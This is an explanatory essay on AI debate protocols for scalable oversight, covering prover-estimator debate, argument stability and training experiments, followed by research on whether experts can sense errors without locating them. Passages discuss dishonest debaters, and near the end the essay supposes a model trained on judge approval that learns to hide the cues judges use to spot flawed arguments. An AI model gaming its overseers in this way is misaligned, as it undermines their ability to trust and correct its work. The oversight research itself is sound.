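A dishonest Bob could say the same things about a sound argument. But an honest Alice who knows that every subclaim is true also knows that all his doubts are too strong, so she can always predict the direction of his error. If he spreads his doubt thinly over many subclaims, though, each error will be small and she will gain little by pointing one out.

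Stability measures how thinly Bob can spread his doubt over the subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims never cause an error of more than ρ × ε in the probability of the conclusion. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates this with studies of a drug, in a case where ρ is 4. For instance, suppose that a drug works if more than half of 90 studies support it, and 60 do. To deny that the drug works, Bob has to suppose that at least 15 of those 60 studies are wrong. Even if he spreads that doubt evenly, he must give each of the 60 a 25% chance of being wrong. An error of 0.25 in the probability of each study can thus cause an error of 1 in the probability that the drug works, which is 4 times as large.

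Here is how Alice does in a one-round debate if she correctly answers that the drug works:

| Bob's strategy | Opening answer | Consistency | Judge's decision | Alice's average total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.063 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Gives the drug a 10% chance, then tells the truth about the studies | 0.006 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.231 |
| Gives the drug a 10% chance and doubts the studies to match | 0.006 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.231 |

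If Bob lies about the drug and then tells the truth about the studies, he contradicts himself. If he keeps up the lie, he has to give each supporting study a 22.5% chance of being wrong, and the judge will rule against him on any one of them. Either way, he later loses much more than the little the lie saved him on the opening answer. In longer debates, the growing weights keep Bob from building an early lead that outweighs the penalty for being caught.

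With a deductive proof, small errors about the steps let Bob be much more wrong about the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion depends on q steps, all of them true. By the union bound, the chance that at least one step is false is at most the sum of their separate chances of being false. If Bob gives each step at most an ε chance of being false, he can give the whole chain at most a q × ε chance of being unsound, so ρ is at most q. He can reach this limit by saying that exactly one step is false and is equally likely to be any of them. Each step's probability is then wrong by only 1/q, while his probability for the conclusion is wrong by 1, so ρ = q for a chain of q indispensable steps.

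An objection that names the faulty step is at the opposite extreme. Suppose Alice argues that a proof fails because step 7 is false, and concedes all the other steps. Bob can defend the proof only by raising his probability for step 7, so his error about the proof can't be larger than his error about that step. Alice's argument has ρ = 1, the lowest possible value.

These values determine how much work the protocol saves. If Bob picked subclaims at random, developers would need on the order of q^d debates to see him catch one well-hidden false step. With prover-estimator debate, they need on the order of ρ^d. When claims are split into 90 studies over three rounds, that reduces the number of debates from roughly 90^3, or 729,000, to roughly 4^3, or 64. When a proof is split into ten indispensable steps over three rounds, both methods need roughly 10^3, or 1,000, so the protocol saves least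 on long deductive proofs.

### The theorem and its cost

Let V be Alice's average total reward. The main theorem has two parts.

- **Completeness.** If Alice knows the right answer to every subclaim and her arguments are ρ-stable, she can guarantee that V ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1), however Bob plays.
- **Soundness.** Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply for which V ≤ P[correct]/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here P[correct] is the share of questions that Alice answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation.

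With ρ = 4 and three rounds, an honest and knowledgeable Alice earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. If she is right about only 60% of questions, she earns at most about 0.0023 plus η. Training that rewards Alice should therefore push her towards correct answers. Suppose she lacks a stable argument for at most 1% of questions, and lacks some of the answers she needs for at most another 1%. Then she will get fewer than 5% of questions wrong if training comes close enough to an equilibrium in which she commits to a strategy and Bob gives his best reply.

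Soundness doesn't depend on stability. Bob can keep Alice's reward low even when she deliberately builds a fragile argument out of subclaims that nobody can settle.

Bob needs at most on the order of q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η² operations to reply, where n is the length of the question and an operation may include consulting Alice's strategy. The exponential factor arises because Bob needs a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, and 2^(3q) is then about a billion. For the 90 drug studies, it is about 10^81. The bound is therefore useful only when the number of subclaims is small, which is a limitation because one way to make an argument stable is to rest it on many pieces of evidence. Longer debates also require more computation. Each extra round divides the honest reward by ρ, so η has to shrink by the same factor, and the number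 of operations Bob needs rises by a factor of more than ρ².

The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it doesn't give developers a way to find one. It uses a procedure that starts with equal probabilities for every combination. The procedure searches for a test, built from calls to Alice, that can distinguish Bob's answers from the true ones, adjusts Bob's probabilities to defeat that test, and then searches for another. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test remains, and Alice can't predict Bob's errors well enough to exploit them. But every adjustment uses the true answers, which nobody in the debate has, so developers have to hope that ordinary training will produce a similar strategy.

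The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. On any one question, Bob's probabilities may be badly wrong and Alice may earn a good reward for a false answer. Developers can tell from her average reward whether training has worked, but a judge deciding whether to accept one doubtful argument learns little from the score of one debate.

The protocol by Li and colleagues removes several of these weaknesses. In it, Bob either shows that an argument is too fragile or checks part of it at random. The protocol needs no probability estimates, and the same measure of stability determines which subclaims Bob picks most often. If Alice's answer is false, he has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of exposing her in each debate. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, so 191 debates give him a 95% chance of exposing her at least once. For the proof with three levels of ten indispensable steps,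 he would need about 3,000. This guarantee holds for every question, and each side does best by being honest whatever the other side does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's best reply may depend on Alice's strategy in complicated ways.

In this newer protocol, Bob doesn't need to suspect anything. He only has to understand the argument's structure. This suggests that much of the protection in prover-estimator debate comes from requiring a stable argument. Bob's suspicions may still be informative, but the guarantee doesn't require them to be better than Alice's.

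### True arguments that lose

The drawback of this protection is that a correct but fragile argument can fail. Suppose the developers set ρ at 4 and allow two rounds, and Alice has a true proof with ten necessary steps, each of which has ten necessary parts. Bob dishonestly gives the conclusion no chance of being true. He says exactly one step is false, which leaves each step with a 90% chance of being true. He then spreads his doubt about the step Alice chooses over its ten parts, giving each a 99% chance of being true. His probabilities are consistent throughout. The judge finds that the part Alice chose is true, and she earns 0.01. A stable argument would have earned her at least 1/64, or about 0.016.

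She still does slightly better than she would with a false proof of the same shape, which would earn her zero on average. But the difference shrinks by a factor of ten with each further round. The developers could raise ρ to 10 so that the protocol accepts such proofs, but they would then have to run many more debates.

The protocol allows false alarms about fragile arguments in order to keep its hit rate high. Bob's record doesn't affect this tradeoff. ρ is the same whether his past doubts about long proofs were worthless or nearly always justified.

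Li and colleagues think the restriction is natural when an argument relies on fuzzy human judgments, because people should be very suspicious of a conclusion that one such judgment could overturn. Scientists apply a similar test when they combine many studies, dropping each study in turn to see how much the overall result changes. This defence is less convincing for mathematics, where a good proof may depend on every step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters might have to give machine-checkable proofs of their mathematical subclaims and use the protocol for the rest.

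Alice can also try to replace a fragile argument with a sturdier one. In the programming example, she could write enough tests that the code would probably be sound even if a few tests proved little. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a general method, based on an idea of John von Neumann's, that takes a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence. But the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. If 60 studies of a drug all used the same faulty data, Alice could truthfully say that most studies support it and still be wrong. Someone has to notice the shared data, and Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge could reliably do so with even three pieces of evidence.

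### The objection from the original examples

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive debate. In her view, the protocol does not solve the examples in Barnes and Christiano's original post. The difficulty there was accepting honest arguments that look obfuscated, as well as rejecting dishonest ones.

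Barnes wanted a protocol that could accept a long proof about primality tests but not the argument about the factors of RSA-2048, because the debaters would have known where to look for a flaw in the proof. Prover-estimator debate treats the two arguments the same way because it measures only how fragile they are.

Geoffrey Irving replied that he agreed with her first comment. He wanted more debate experiments with human participants and more sets of questions designed to bring out obfuscated arguments, because he thought earlier experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Another researcher, Jacob Pfau, thought the work should significantly change the views of most people who knew about the problem, unless they already saw it as only a completeness problem. Barnes answered that she had always seen it that way.

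Barnes also objected that the definition of stability ruled out any argument in which errors accumulate, including proofs that need every step. She was discussing the 2025 version, which required errors to shrink from the subclaims to the conclusion. The 2026 version lets errors grow by a factor of ρ, so it admits such proofs in principle. But a chain of q steps still has ρ = q, so her main objection still applies.

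Another reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the protocol assumes two similar models, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or information. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may find arguments that Bob can't defend against. The theorem therefore supports the doubts of an opponent about as capable as the arguer, but the overseer in scalable oversight is usually less capable and less well informed.

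### Training models on the protocol

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the two roles. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. Alice had to argue that a particular answer was correct. Both debaters began as copies of a small Llama model with about one billion parameters. Two stronger commercial models stood in for the human judge, with a majority vote over several checks.

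Guan and Hou ran up to 100 training rounds. In each round, they adjusted the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the truth. They updated the prover with reinforcement learning every fifth round, so that the estimator had time to respond to each change.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. Models with three billion and eight billion parameters did no better, although training the largest for 120 rounds took four days. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level even though it had access to the passage.

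Guan and Hou don't regard this as a refutation of the protocol, but they argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, because rewards that favour honesty in theory may not give a model a usable signal during training. That worry is reasonable, because the theorem establishes only that a good estimator exists. But their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from simpler ones. The models were small, the debates were shallow, the stand-in judges gave noisy verdicts, and the training didn't directly reward the prover for splitting claims sensibly. The experiment also included no deliberately obfuscated arguments, so it didn't test the problem the protocol was meant to address.

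The estimator's answers near 50% amount to doubting every subclaim equally. A capable prover could have gained about half a point whenever the judge ruled on a true subclaim that the estimator had rated this way. The protocol relies on the prover being able to gain from empty doubts to discourage them, but the prover in these experiments was too weak to do so.

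## Can experts detect an error without knowing where it is?

Prover-estimator debate can work even if Bob's doubts are poorly informed, but a rule that gives weight to people's suspicions works only if they can tell flawed arguments from sound ones better than chance (d′ above zero), even when they can't point to the flaw. The most direct tests of this ability come from radiology.

### Half a second with a mammogram

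Radiologists often say that when a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, appears on the screen, they "just know it's bad", as one researcher told WBUR (2016). Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) tested this in *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*. They showed radiologists each image for half a second, followed by a blank outline of the breast. The radiologists clicked on the most likely location of an abnormality and rated how likely it was that there was one.

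In one experiment, 15 breast radiologists judged 120 images of single breasts. A third of the images contained a subtle abnormality, a third came from healthy women, and a third showed the normal breast of a woman with an abnormality in the other one. The radiologists distinguished abnormal breasts from those of healthy women with a d′ of 1.16, which corresponds to about 72% accuracy if misses and false alarms occur at equal rates. But when they clicked on the image to locate the abnormality, they did not hit it significantly more often than random clicks would have, which was 6% of the time. In the team's earlier work, people without medical training could not tell normal from abnormal images at all, so radiologists must have learned this skill.

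The radiologists also had a d′ of 0.59, or about 62% correct, when they distinguished healthy women's breasts from the normal breasts of women who had an abnormality on the other side. These images contained no abnormality to locate. The radiologists seemed to be reacting to the fine texture of the tissue. When Evans and colleagues removed the coarse detail from images of both breasts, d′ hardly changed, but when they removed the fine detail, d′ fell from 1.06 to 0.26.

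To see how widely this signal was spread, Evans and colleagues cut out patches that each covered about an eighth of a breast. Radiologists achieved a d′ of 1.47 on patches containing the abnormality, but only 0.33 to 0.40 on patches without it from either breast of the same women, which was still better than chance. If n independent pieces of evidence have the same d′, combining them perfectly multiplies that d′ by √n. Eight patches without the abnormality would then give about 0.9 to 1.1, close to what the radiologists achieved with whole breasts.

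An expert reading an argument could sense an error in the same way. Suppose each step of a flawed 20-step argument shows slight signs of carelessness, with a d′ of 0.25, too little to justify an objection to any one step. A reader who combined the evidence from all 20 would have a d′ of about 1.1. But this works only if the signs appear throughout the argument. If a careful author makes a single slip, the other 19 steps contain no sign of it, so a reader who overlooks the slip has no other evidence to combine.

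### Did they really not know where it was?

Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, questioned whether the radiologists had detected abnormalities without knowing where they were. A result no better than chance doesn't prove that someone has no information, and a click just outside the abnormality counts as a complete failure. They tested 12 very experienced readers on 160 images. Half of the images contained a single mass, and half showed dense tissue, which makes a mass hard to see.

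On the hard images, shown for a quarter of a second, readers who correctly reported a mass clicked on it 10.8% of the time, compared with 4.4% for random clicks. When clicks within a margin around the mass also counted, the figures were 20.4% and 9.1%. When readers had a full second, they clicked directly on the mass about 24% of the time. On one image, three readers who had correctly reported a mass clicked on the same harmless feature. That feature was probably why they reported a mass, much as a judge might reject a flawed argument because of a step that is fine.

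People may also have information about location that they don't report. In *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* (2019), Carrigan, Curby and colleagues showed radiologists a chest X-ray for a fifth of a second, then asked them to press a key when a faint grey dot appeared. They responded faster if the dot was on the same side as a nodule in the X-ray, although the nodule was irrelevant to the task. A judge who can't name a faulty step might therefore do better than chance at guessing which half of an argument contains it.

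The only abnormalities in Carrigan and colleagues' mammograms were distinct masses, whereas Evans and colleagues also included tissue distortions with no clear boundary. Carrigan and colleagues accept that a general impression might reveal an abnormality with no definite location. Their objection also doesn't apply to the normal breasts and patches, which had no mass to find. But their results cast doubt on the idea that radiologists often detect a distinct mass with no idea where it is.

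### Subtracting the lucky guesses

Luck can also make a judge seem able to detect errors without locating them. A judge who suspects many arguments will be right about some of them by chance, and usually won't be able to find the flaw in those. *Detecting Unidentified Changes* (Howe and Webb, 2014) showed how to estimate the number of these lucky hits, using a method that would work for any judge.

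Suppose a judge reads A flawed arguments and suspects Y of them. The judge also suspects a share P of the sound arguments, which is the false-alarm rate. Assume that the judge truly sees the flaw in K arguments and guesses about the rest, saying "flawed" as often as for sound arguments. Then the hits consist of the K flaws that the judge saw plus a share P of the A − K that the judge didn't see:

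Y = K + P(A − K)

Solving for K gives:

K = (Y − PA)/(1 − P)

Of the Y flawed arguments the judge suspects, K are detected from real evidence and the other Y − K are lucky hits. Suppose the judge suspects 28 of 40 flawed arguments and 20% of sound ones. Since 20% of 40 is 8, K is (28 − 8)/0.8 = 25, so three hits are luck. If the judge names the right step in 18 of the 28, only about three of the other ten can be lucky hits. In the remaining seven or so, the judge apparently has real evidence of a flaw without knowing where it is.

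A judge who has to choose a step every time will also choose the right one by chance in a few of the lucky hits. Howe and Webb therefore multiply the number of lucky hits, Y − K, by Q, the chance that a blind guess about the location is wrong. The expected number of unlocated hits from luck alone is N = Q(Y − K).

Carrigan and colleagues used this method but printed the formula as N = Q(Y − PA)/(1 − P), which is Q times K. This is almost certainly a misprint, because their results make sense only with the full formula. The printed version would include masses the reader truly saw among the lucky guesses. In the example above, it would give 25 instead of 3. For a reader who found 18 of 20 easy masses with a d′ of 2.4, it would predict about 16 unlocated detections. Carrigan and colleagues observed only about four on the easy images, which they say might be more than luck would produce.

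On the hard images, detections without location were no more common than expected from lucky guesses. This comparison was read off a graph because there were too few such trials for a reliable statistical test, so it is weak evidence against detection without location.

The correction, too, has a weakness, because it treats every false alarm as a blind guess. In signal detection theory, a false alarm usually comes from a real but misleading impression. The two judges described earlier both had a d′ of about 1.4, so they were equally good at telling flawed arguments from sound ones. The first suspected 14 of 20 flawed arguments and 20% of the sound ones, while the second, who was warier, suspected 17 of the 20 and 37.5% of the sound ones. Yet the correction implies that the first actually detected 12.5 flaws and the second 15.2. The correction is safest for comparing judges with similar false-alarm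 rates.

### Errors that alter the whole picture

Howe and Webb wanted to settle an older dispute about whether people can sense a change in a scene before they see what has changed. In an experiment by Ronald Rensink, people pressed a key when they first detected a change and again when they could identify it. About 30% regularly took more than a second between the two. But when Daniel Simons and colleagues repeated the experiment, over 80% of the people who met this one-second standard failed to meet a 1.5-second one. Those who met the one-second standard also raised more false alarms than the others, so they may simply have pressed the key at the first hint of a change and then waited to confirm it.

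Howe and Webb removed the chance to confirm by showing each pair of pictures only once. In each of four experiments, ten people saw 100 pairs with a change and 40 without. They said whether anything had changed and, if so, what. The table gives the average results for the 100 pairs with a change:

| What changed | Detected | Identified | Detected but not identified | Expected from luck |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
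| One feature of a woman's appearance, such as her glasses | 73.0 | 60.0 | 13.0 | 8.7 |
| The same, with the photographs upside down | 67.6 | 47.2 | 20.4 | 10.9 |
| Three of 30 red and green disks, all from one colour to the other | 88.7 | 64.2 | 24.5 | 3.2 |
| Two of 15 rectangles, whose red and green halves swapped places | 56.5 | 45.3 | 11.2 | 7.6 |

When three of the disks changed, people often knew that something had changed but couldn't pick out any of the three. The change altered the overall balance of red and green, which they could notice without remembering any particular disk. Swapping the halves of a rectangle didn't alter that balance, and the number of changes people noticed but couldn't identify was no longer significantly above chance.

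These experiments suggest which errors in an argument a reader might sense without finding them. Readers may notice that the conclusion is too strong for the evidence, or that a hard problem has become easy too quickly, as some mathematicians do when reading proofs. A mistaken minus sign in the middle of a page is more like a swapped rectangle, because it changes the answer but leaves the argument looking as it would if the sign were right.

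### How far to trust one person's hunch

Radiologists can detect a signal of breast cancer in mammograms before any tumour is visible. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 23 radiologists 200 images for half a second each. Forty of the images showed no visible sign of cancer but came from women who developed it about two years later. A reader's area under the curve is the chance that they give a randomly chosen abnormal image a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. The median was 0.813 for visible cancers and 0.555 for the early scans. A score of 0.555 is equivalent to a d′ of only about 0.2, but 20 of the 23 readers scored above 0.5 on the early scans.

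Brennan and colleagues also cite research on women called back by radiologists who felt something was wrong but couldn't locate it. Over the next three to ten years, these women's risk of large, aggressive cancers was 1.4 to 6.6 times that of other women. Anyone scoring the radiologists at the time would have counted many of these suspicions as false alarms. An overseer's correct suspicion about an argument can also be counted as a false alarm if nobody has found the error yet.

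Individual hunches are unreliable, however. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (2023), Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues had 39 readers rate the same 160 mammograms twice, about seven weeks apart. The readers' overall accuracy was nearly the same both times, but they often suspected different mammograms. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the median reader's agreement with their own earlier ratings was 0.52, and agreement between readers was 0.31. But the average of all 39 readers' ratings for each mammogram was much more consistent, with an agreement of 0.96 between the two rounds.

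By a standard formula, if the agreement between single readers is r, the average of n readers has a reliability of nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). With r = 0.31, five readers would reach about 0.69 and ten about 0.82. Averaging removes random variation between readers but not a prejudice they share. If ten readers all distrust unfamiliar notation, for example, their average will reliably reflect how unfamiliar the notation is.

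Gandomkar and colleagues also found that a strong suspicion was much more informative than a lack of suspicion. The 160 images included 40 cancers, 40 normal images, and 80 earlier scans of women who later had cancer. Among the 20 images that a reader found most suspicious, an average of 11 were cancers and 2 were normal, for a likelihood ratio of 5.5. Among the 20 least suspicious, an average of 5 were cancers and 4 were normal, so an image that raised little suspicion was about as likely to be a cancer as to be normal.

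Someone judging an argument usually has much longer than half a second. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) compared radiologists who saw each mammogram for half a second with others who could look as long as they liked but were asked for their gut feeling. The extra time made no consistent difference to their performance. A thorough examination is much better than either. The paper cites chest X-ray research in which radiologists had a d′ of 1.0 after a fifth of a second and 2.5 after normal viewing.

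A hunch is useful to a judge only if it adds something to what careful reading has found. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* (2021) examines this question with 19 radiologists and 60 mammograms. The 19 cancers among them had each been missed by one of the two radiologists who originally read the scan. The study reports that first impressions contained evidence of cancer that detailed inspection had not captured. If the same is true of arguments, a judge should record a suspicion before checking the steps, and should not discard it just because the check finds nothing.

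Even a real signal can produce mostly false alarms when the abnormality is rare. About half of the images in most of these experiments were abnormal, but Evans and colleagues put the share of women with cancer in ordinary screening at about 0.3%. If radiologists glanced at the mammograms of 10,000 women and were right about 75% of those with cancer and 75% of those without, they would suspect about 22 of the 30 women with cancer and about 2,500 of the 9,970 without.

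### Word puzzles and sick children

Word puzzles can produce a similar feeling. In *Intuition in the Context of Discovery* (1990), Kenneth Bowers and colleagues showed people two sets of three words. One set was solvable, meaning that a fourth word goes with all three, as "card" does with "playing, credit, report". The other set, such as "still, pages, music", had no such word. Even when people couldn't find the fourth word, they chose the solvable set modestly but reliably more often than chance.

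Bowers and colleagues also gave people a series of clues to a single word and asked for a guess after each clue. The clues for "fruit", for example, began with "red", "nut" and "bowl". The guesses tended to move closer in meaning to the answer before people thought they might have found it. The feeling that a solution existed seems to have come from partial knowledge that built up gradually.

Sensing that words belong together is more like reading an argument than looking at a mammogram is, but it differs from sensing that a claim is false. The sentences of an obfuscated argument may all fit well together, so a reader who relies on coherence might feel reassured.

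*Clinicians' Gut Feeling about Serious Infections in Children* (2012), by Ann Van den Bruel and colleagues, followed 3,890 children who saw a doctor in Flanders, Belgium. The doctors recorded their clinical assessment and, separately, whether they felt that something was wrong, even if they weren't sure why. They judged that 3,369 of the children did not have a serious illness, but six of these later went to hospital with a serious infection.

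The doctors had a bad feeling about two of the six children with serious infections and 44 of the other 3,363 children. That is a hit rate of 33% and a false-alarm rate of 1.3%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5. This is strong evidence by the standards of most medical signs, and it added information to an examination that had found nothing serious. But because serious infections were so rare, only 2 of the 46 children the doctors worried about had one. The likelihood ratio is also very uncertain because there were only six cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.9 to 82.

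Doctors had these gut feelings more often when a child was drowsy or didn't laugh, and especially when the parents said that this illness was different from anything they had seen before. Van den Bruel and colleagues concluded that a gut feeling should lead a doctor to seek a second opinion or do more tests. They also thought that doctors could improve by working out where the feeling had come from. However, asking people to explain an intuition can sometimes make it worse, an effect called verbal overshadowing.

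### A confident intuition that barely works

People also feel they can tell when someone is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combined experiments with more than 24,000 judges, who usually had no special equipment or outside evidence. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They judged 47% of lies and 39% of true statements to be lies, so a judgment that someone was lying had a likelihood ratio of only 1.2.

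| Suspicion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | d′ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mammogram seen for half a second* | 72% | 28% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Doctor's gut feeling about a child | 33% | 1.3% | 25.5 | 1.8 |
| Judgment that someone is lying | 47% | 39% | 1.2 | 0.2 |

*Assuming equal rates of misses and false alarms.

The doctors' d′ was about one and a half times the radiologists', but their likelihood ratio was ten times as large, mostly because they used a stricter criterion. They reported a bad feeling about very few children, so each report was stronger evidence, but they missed four of the six serious infections. Likewise, a judge who mentions only strong suspicions can provide good evidence with each one and still let most flawed arguments through.

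Bond and DePaulo found that professionals such as police officers were no better than other people at detecting lies. An earlier review by DePaulo and colleagues, *The Accuracy-Confidence Correlation in the Detection of Deception* (1997), found almost no relationship between people's confidence in their judgments and their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04.

One reason is that liars don't give themselves away consistently. *Cues to Deception* (2003), also by DePaulo and colleagues, examined 158 possible signs of lying and found that many had little or no connection with it. Liars also try to look honest. And people who accept a lie often never find out, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

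People can do better when allowed to ask questions and check quotations, as the judges in Michael and colleagues' consultancies were, but then they are relying on more than a hunch.

### When an intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman studied the errors of intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein studied experts who make good decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an intuition is likely to be skilled if the environment contains regular cues to what is true or what will happen, and the person has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that a person's confidence in an intuition is not a good enough reason to trust it.

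Klein's book *Sources of Power* (1998) describes a fire lieutenant whose crew was fighting what seemed to be a kitchen fire. Their water had little effect, and the living room was hotter and quieter than he expected. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement below them. He didn't know it was there, but he had seen enough fires to know that this one wasn't behaving like a kitchen fire.

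Lie detection fails both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since the cues are weak and the feedback is poor. Radiology is a mixed case. Disease changes tissue in regular ways, and radiologists see thousands of images a year. But Kahneman later wrote in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that radiologists often don't learn whether their diagnoses were right. Better feedback might therefore improve their half-second impressions.

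Judges of AI arguments can easily get enough practice, because models can supply any number of arguments. Feedback is harder to arrange. Developers can give judges problems with known answers, ask them to rate their suspicion before any detailed checking, and then immediately tell them whether the argument was sound. But for the research projects and large programs that most need oversight, judges may not learn whether they were right until much later, if ever. The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts was found within a day, but a bad choice in a social science project might never be found.

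Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was remarkably good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by touch and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease. Similarly, if nobody reviews a judge's rejections, nobody finds out when a rejected argument was sound, and the judge may count the rejection as a success. Someone therefore has to check a random sample of the rejected arguments as well as the accepted ones.

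The regularity of the cues is the most doubtful condition. An AI model can adapt to what judges approve of, as a practised liar does, whereas tumours don't adapt to what radiologists have learned. Suppose judges correctly learn that the weakest step of a flawed argument tends to be explained too briefly. If developers reward a model whenever judges accept its arguments, training will favour flawed arguments that lack this sign, and the judges' cue will stop working.

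Cues are more likely to stay reliable if the arguer isn't learning from the judge's reactions, or if a false conclusion forces an argument into an unusual structure. Barnes's physics experts, who could sense that an approach would get messy, may have noticed a cue that came from the argument's structure. Even then, a judge who practised on errors researchers had planted might have learned to recognise only planted errors.

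Kahneman and Klein add that experts are often skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, and may not notice where their skill ends. A number theorist might feel equally uneasy about a proof in number theory and an AI agent's study of voting behaviour, despite having had years of feedback on the first kind of work and none on the second.

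## What demanding a reason does to a judgment

A rule of "show where, or accept" gives no weight to even a skilled expert's doubt unless the expert can name the faulty step. This causes four problems for people. They drop correct doubts they can't put into words. Trying to explain a judgment can make the judgment worse. People may invent reasons to satisfy the rule, often believing them. And searching for a faulty step takes time, which favours whoever writes the longer argument.

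### Doubts that people can't put into words

The judge in the earlier example suspected 14 of 20 flawed arguments and 16 of 80 sound ones. This judge might correctly name the faulty step in nine of the 14 and mistakenly object to a particular step in four of the 16. Counting only objections that name a step would then cut false alarms from 16 to four and raise the likelihood ratio of an objection from 3.5 to 9. But the judge would accept 11 flawed arguments instead of six. Here, requiring a named step acts much like a stricter criterion, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm an accepted error does.

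People often judge by features they find hard to describe. In *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*, Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999) had students read pairs of short stories and rate from 1 to 5 how sound the match was. In one story, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses, the hawk gives him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. A good analogy has the same plot with different characters, such as a country that survives a missile attack, offers to sell its attacker computers, and wins a promise of peace. A superficial match has similar characters, but the eagle gives the sportsman her gift first and he shoots her anyway.

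In the first experiment, some of the 72 students did a crossword before rating each pair of stories. A shared plot raised their ratings about twice as much as shared characters and objects did. The other students had to write down their reasons first, and they mostly compared single actions, such as an attack on a bird in each story. They made about five of these comparisons for every comparison of plots, and 76% of the plot comparisons were vague, along the lines of "the themes were the same". The students could recognise a shared plot much better than they could describe one. A rule that counted only specific written reasons would have excluded much of what made their ratings sensible.

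### When explaining changes the judgment

The best-known evidence that explaining can do harm comes from memory for faces. In *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories* (1990), Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a simulated bank robbery. Half then wrote a description of the robber, and the rest did an unrelated writing task. Those who had described him were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler called this verbal overshadowing and suggested that, because faces are hard to describe, a poor description interferes with a better visual memory.

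Later studies found smaller effects, so Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, repeated the experiment in many laboratories. Participants watched the original 44-second video, spent five minutes describing the robber or listing countries and their capitals, and then looked for him among eight faces. They could also answer that he wasn't there. An error in the first protocol reversed the order of two tasks, so the team ran both versions:

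| Order of tasks | Laboratories | Fall in correct identifications after describing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Description, 20-minute crossword, lineup | 31 | 4 points | 0.9 to 7.2 |
| 20-minute crossword, description, lineup | 22 | 16 points | 12.1 to 20.5 |

The effect is therefore real, but its size depends heavily on timing. It may also partly be a change in how readily people choose someone from a lineup. When people who had described the robber made a mistake, they were more likely than the others to say he wasn't there instead of picking the wrong man. The robber was in every lineup, so this caution could only hurt them. Alogna and colleagues say that lineups without the robber would help to show whether describing him distorts memory or just makes people less willing to choose.

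Other researchers have found verbal overshadowing with colours, music and voices, according to the review *Why do words hurt*. An argument is already in words, so a judge should have less trouble describing it than describing a face. The stories about hawks and computers are a closer comparison, and there too, writing reasons changed people's judgments. Sieck and colleagues' second experiment, with 128 people, gave these average ratings:

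| Task before rating | Same plot, different characters | Same characters, different plot | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Crossword | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Recalling the first story | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Writing reasons | 3.9 | 3.5 | 0.4 |

People who wrote reasons rated the good analogies about the same as everyone else did, but they rated the superficial matches higher. Sieck and colleagues think writing about a feature makes it more prominent in the writer's mind, so features that are easy to describe gain influence. People who wrote reasons were modestly worse at telling the two kinds of analogy apart, a difference that was statistically significant in this experiment but not in the smaller first one.

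The reasons people wrote were also one-sided, with almost eight similarities for every difference. Someone who has to justify accepting an argument might likewise list its strengths and become too generous, while a judge who has to find a fault might become too harsh.

Asking for the reason after the judgment may avoid the problem. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, taught 144 people to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. The task was better suited to remembering earlier examples than to applying explicit rules. For 20 of the 250 practice judgments, one group had to explain their estimate afterwards, well enough for someone else to reproduce it. In a later test, this group's typical error was 6.2 on a 50-point scale, compared with 5.5 for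 people who never had to explain, and the statistical analysis favoured no effect. But people were less confident in a judgment when they had just been made to explain it. A judge with a correct doubt might therefore withdraw it after failing to explain it, which is another reason to record the suspicion first.

### Sincere reasons that are false

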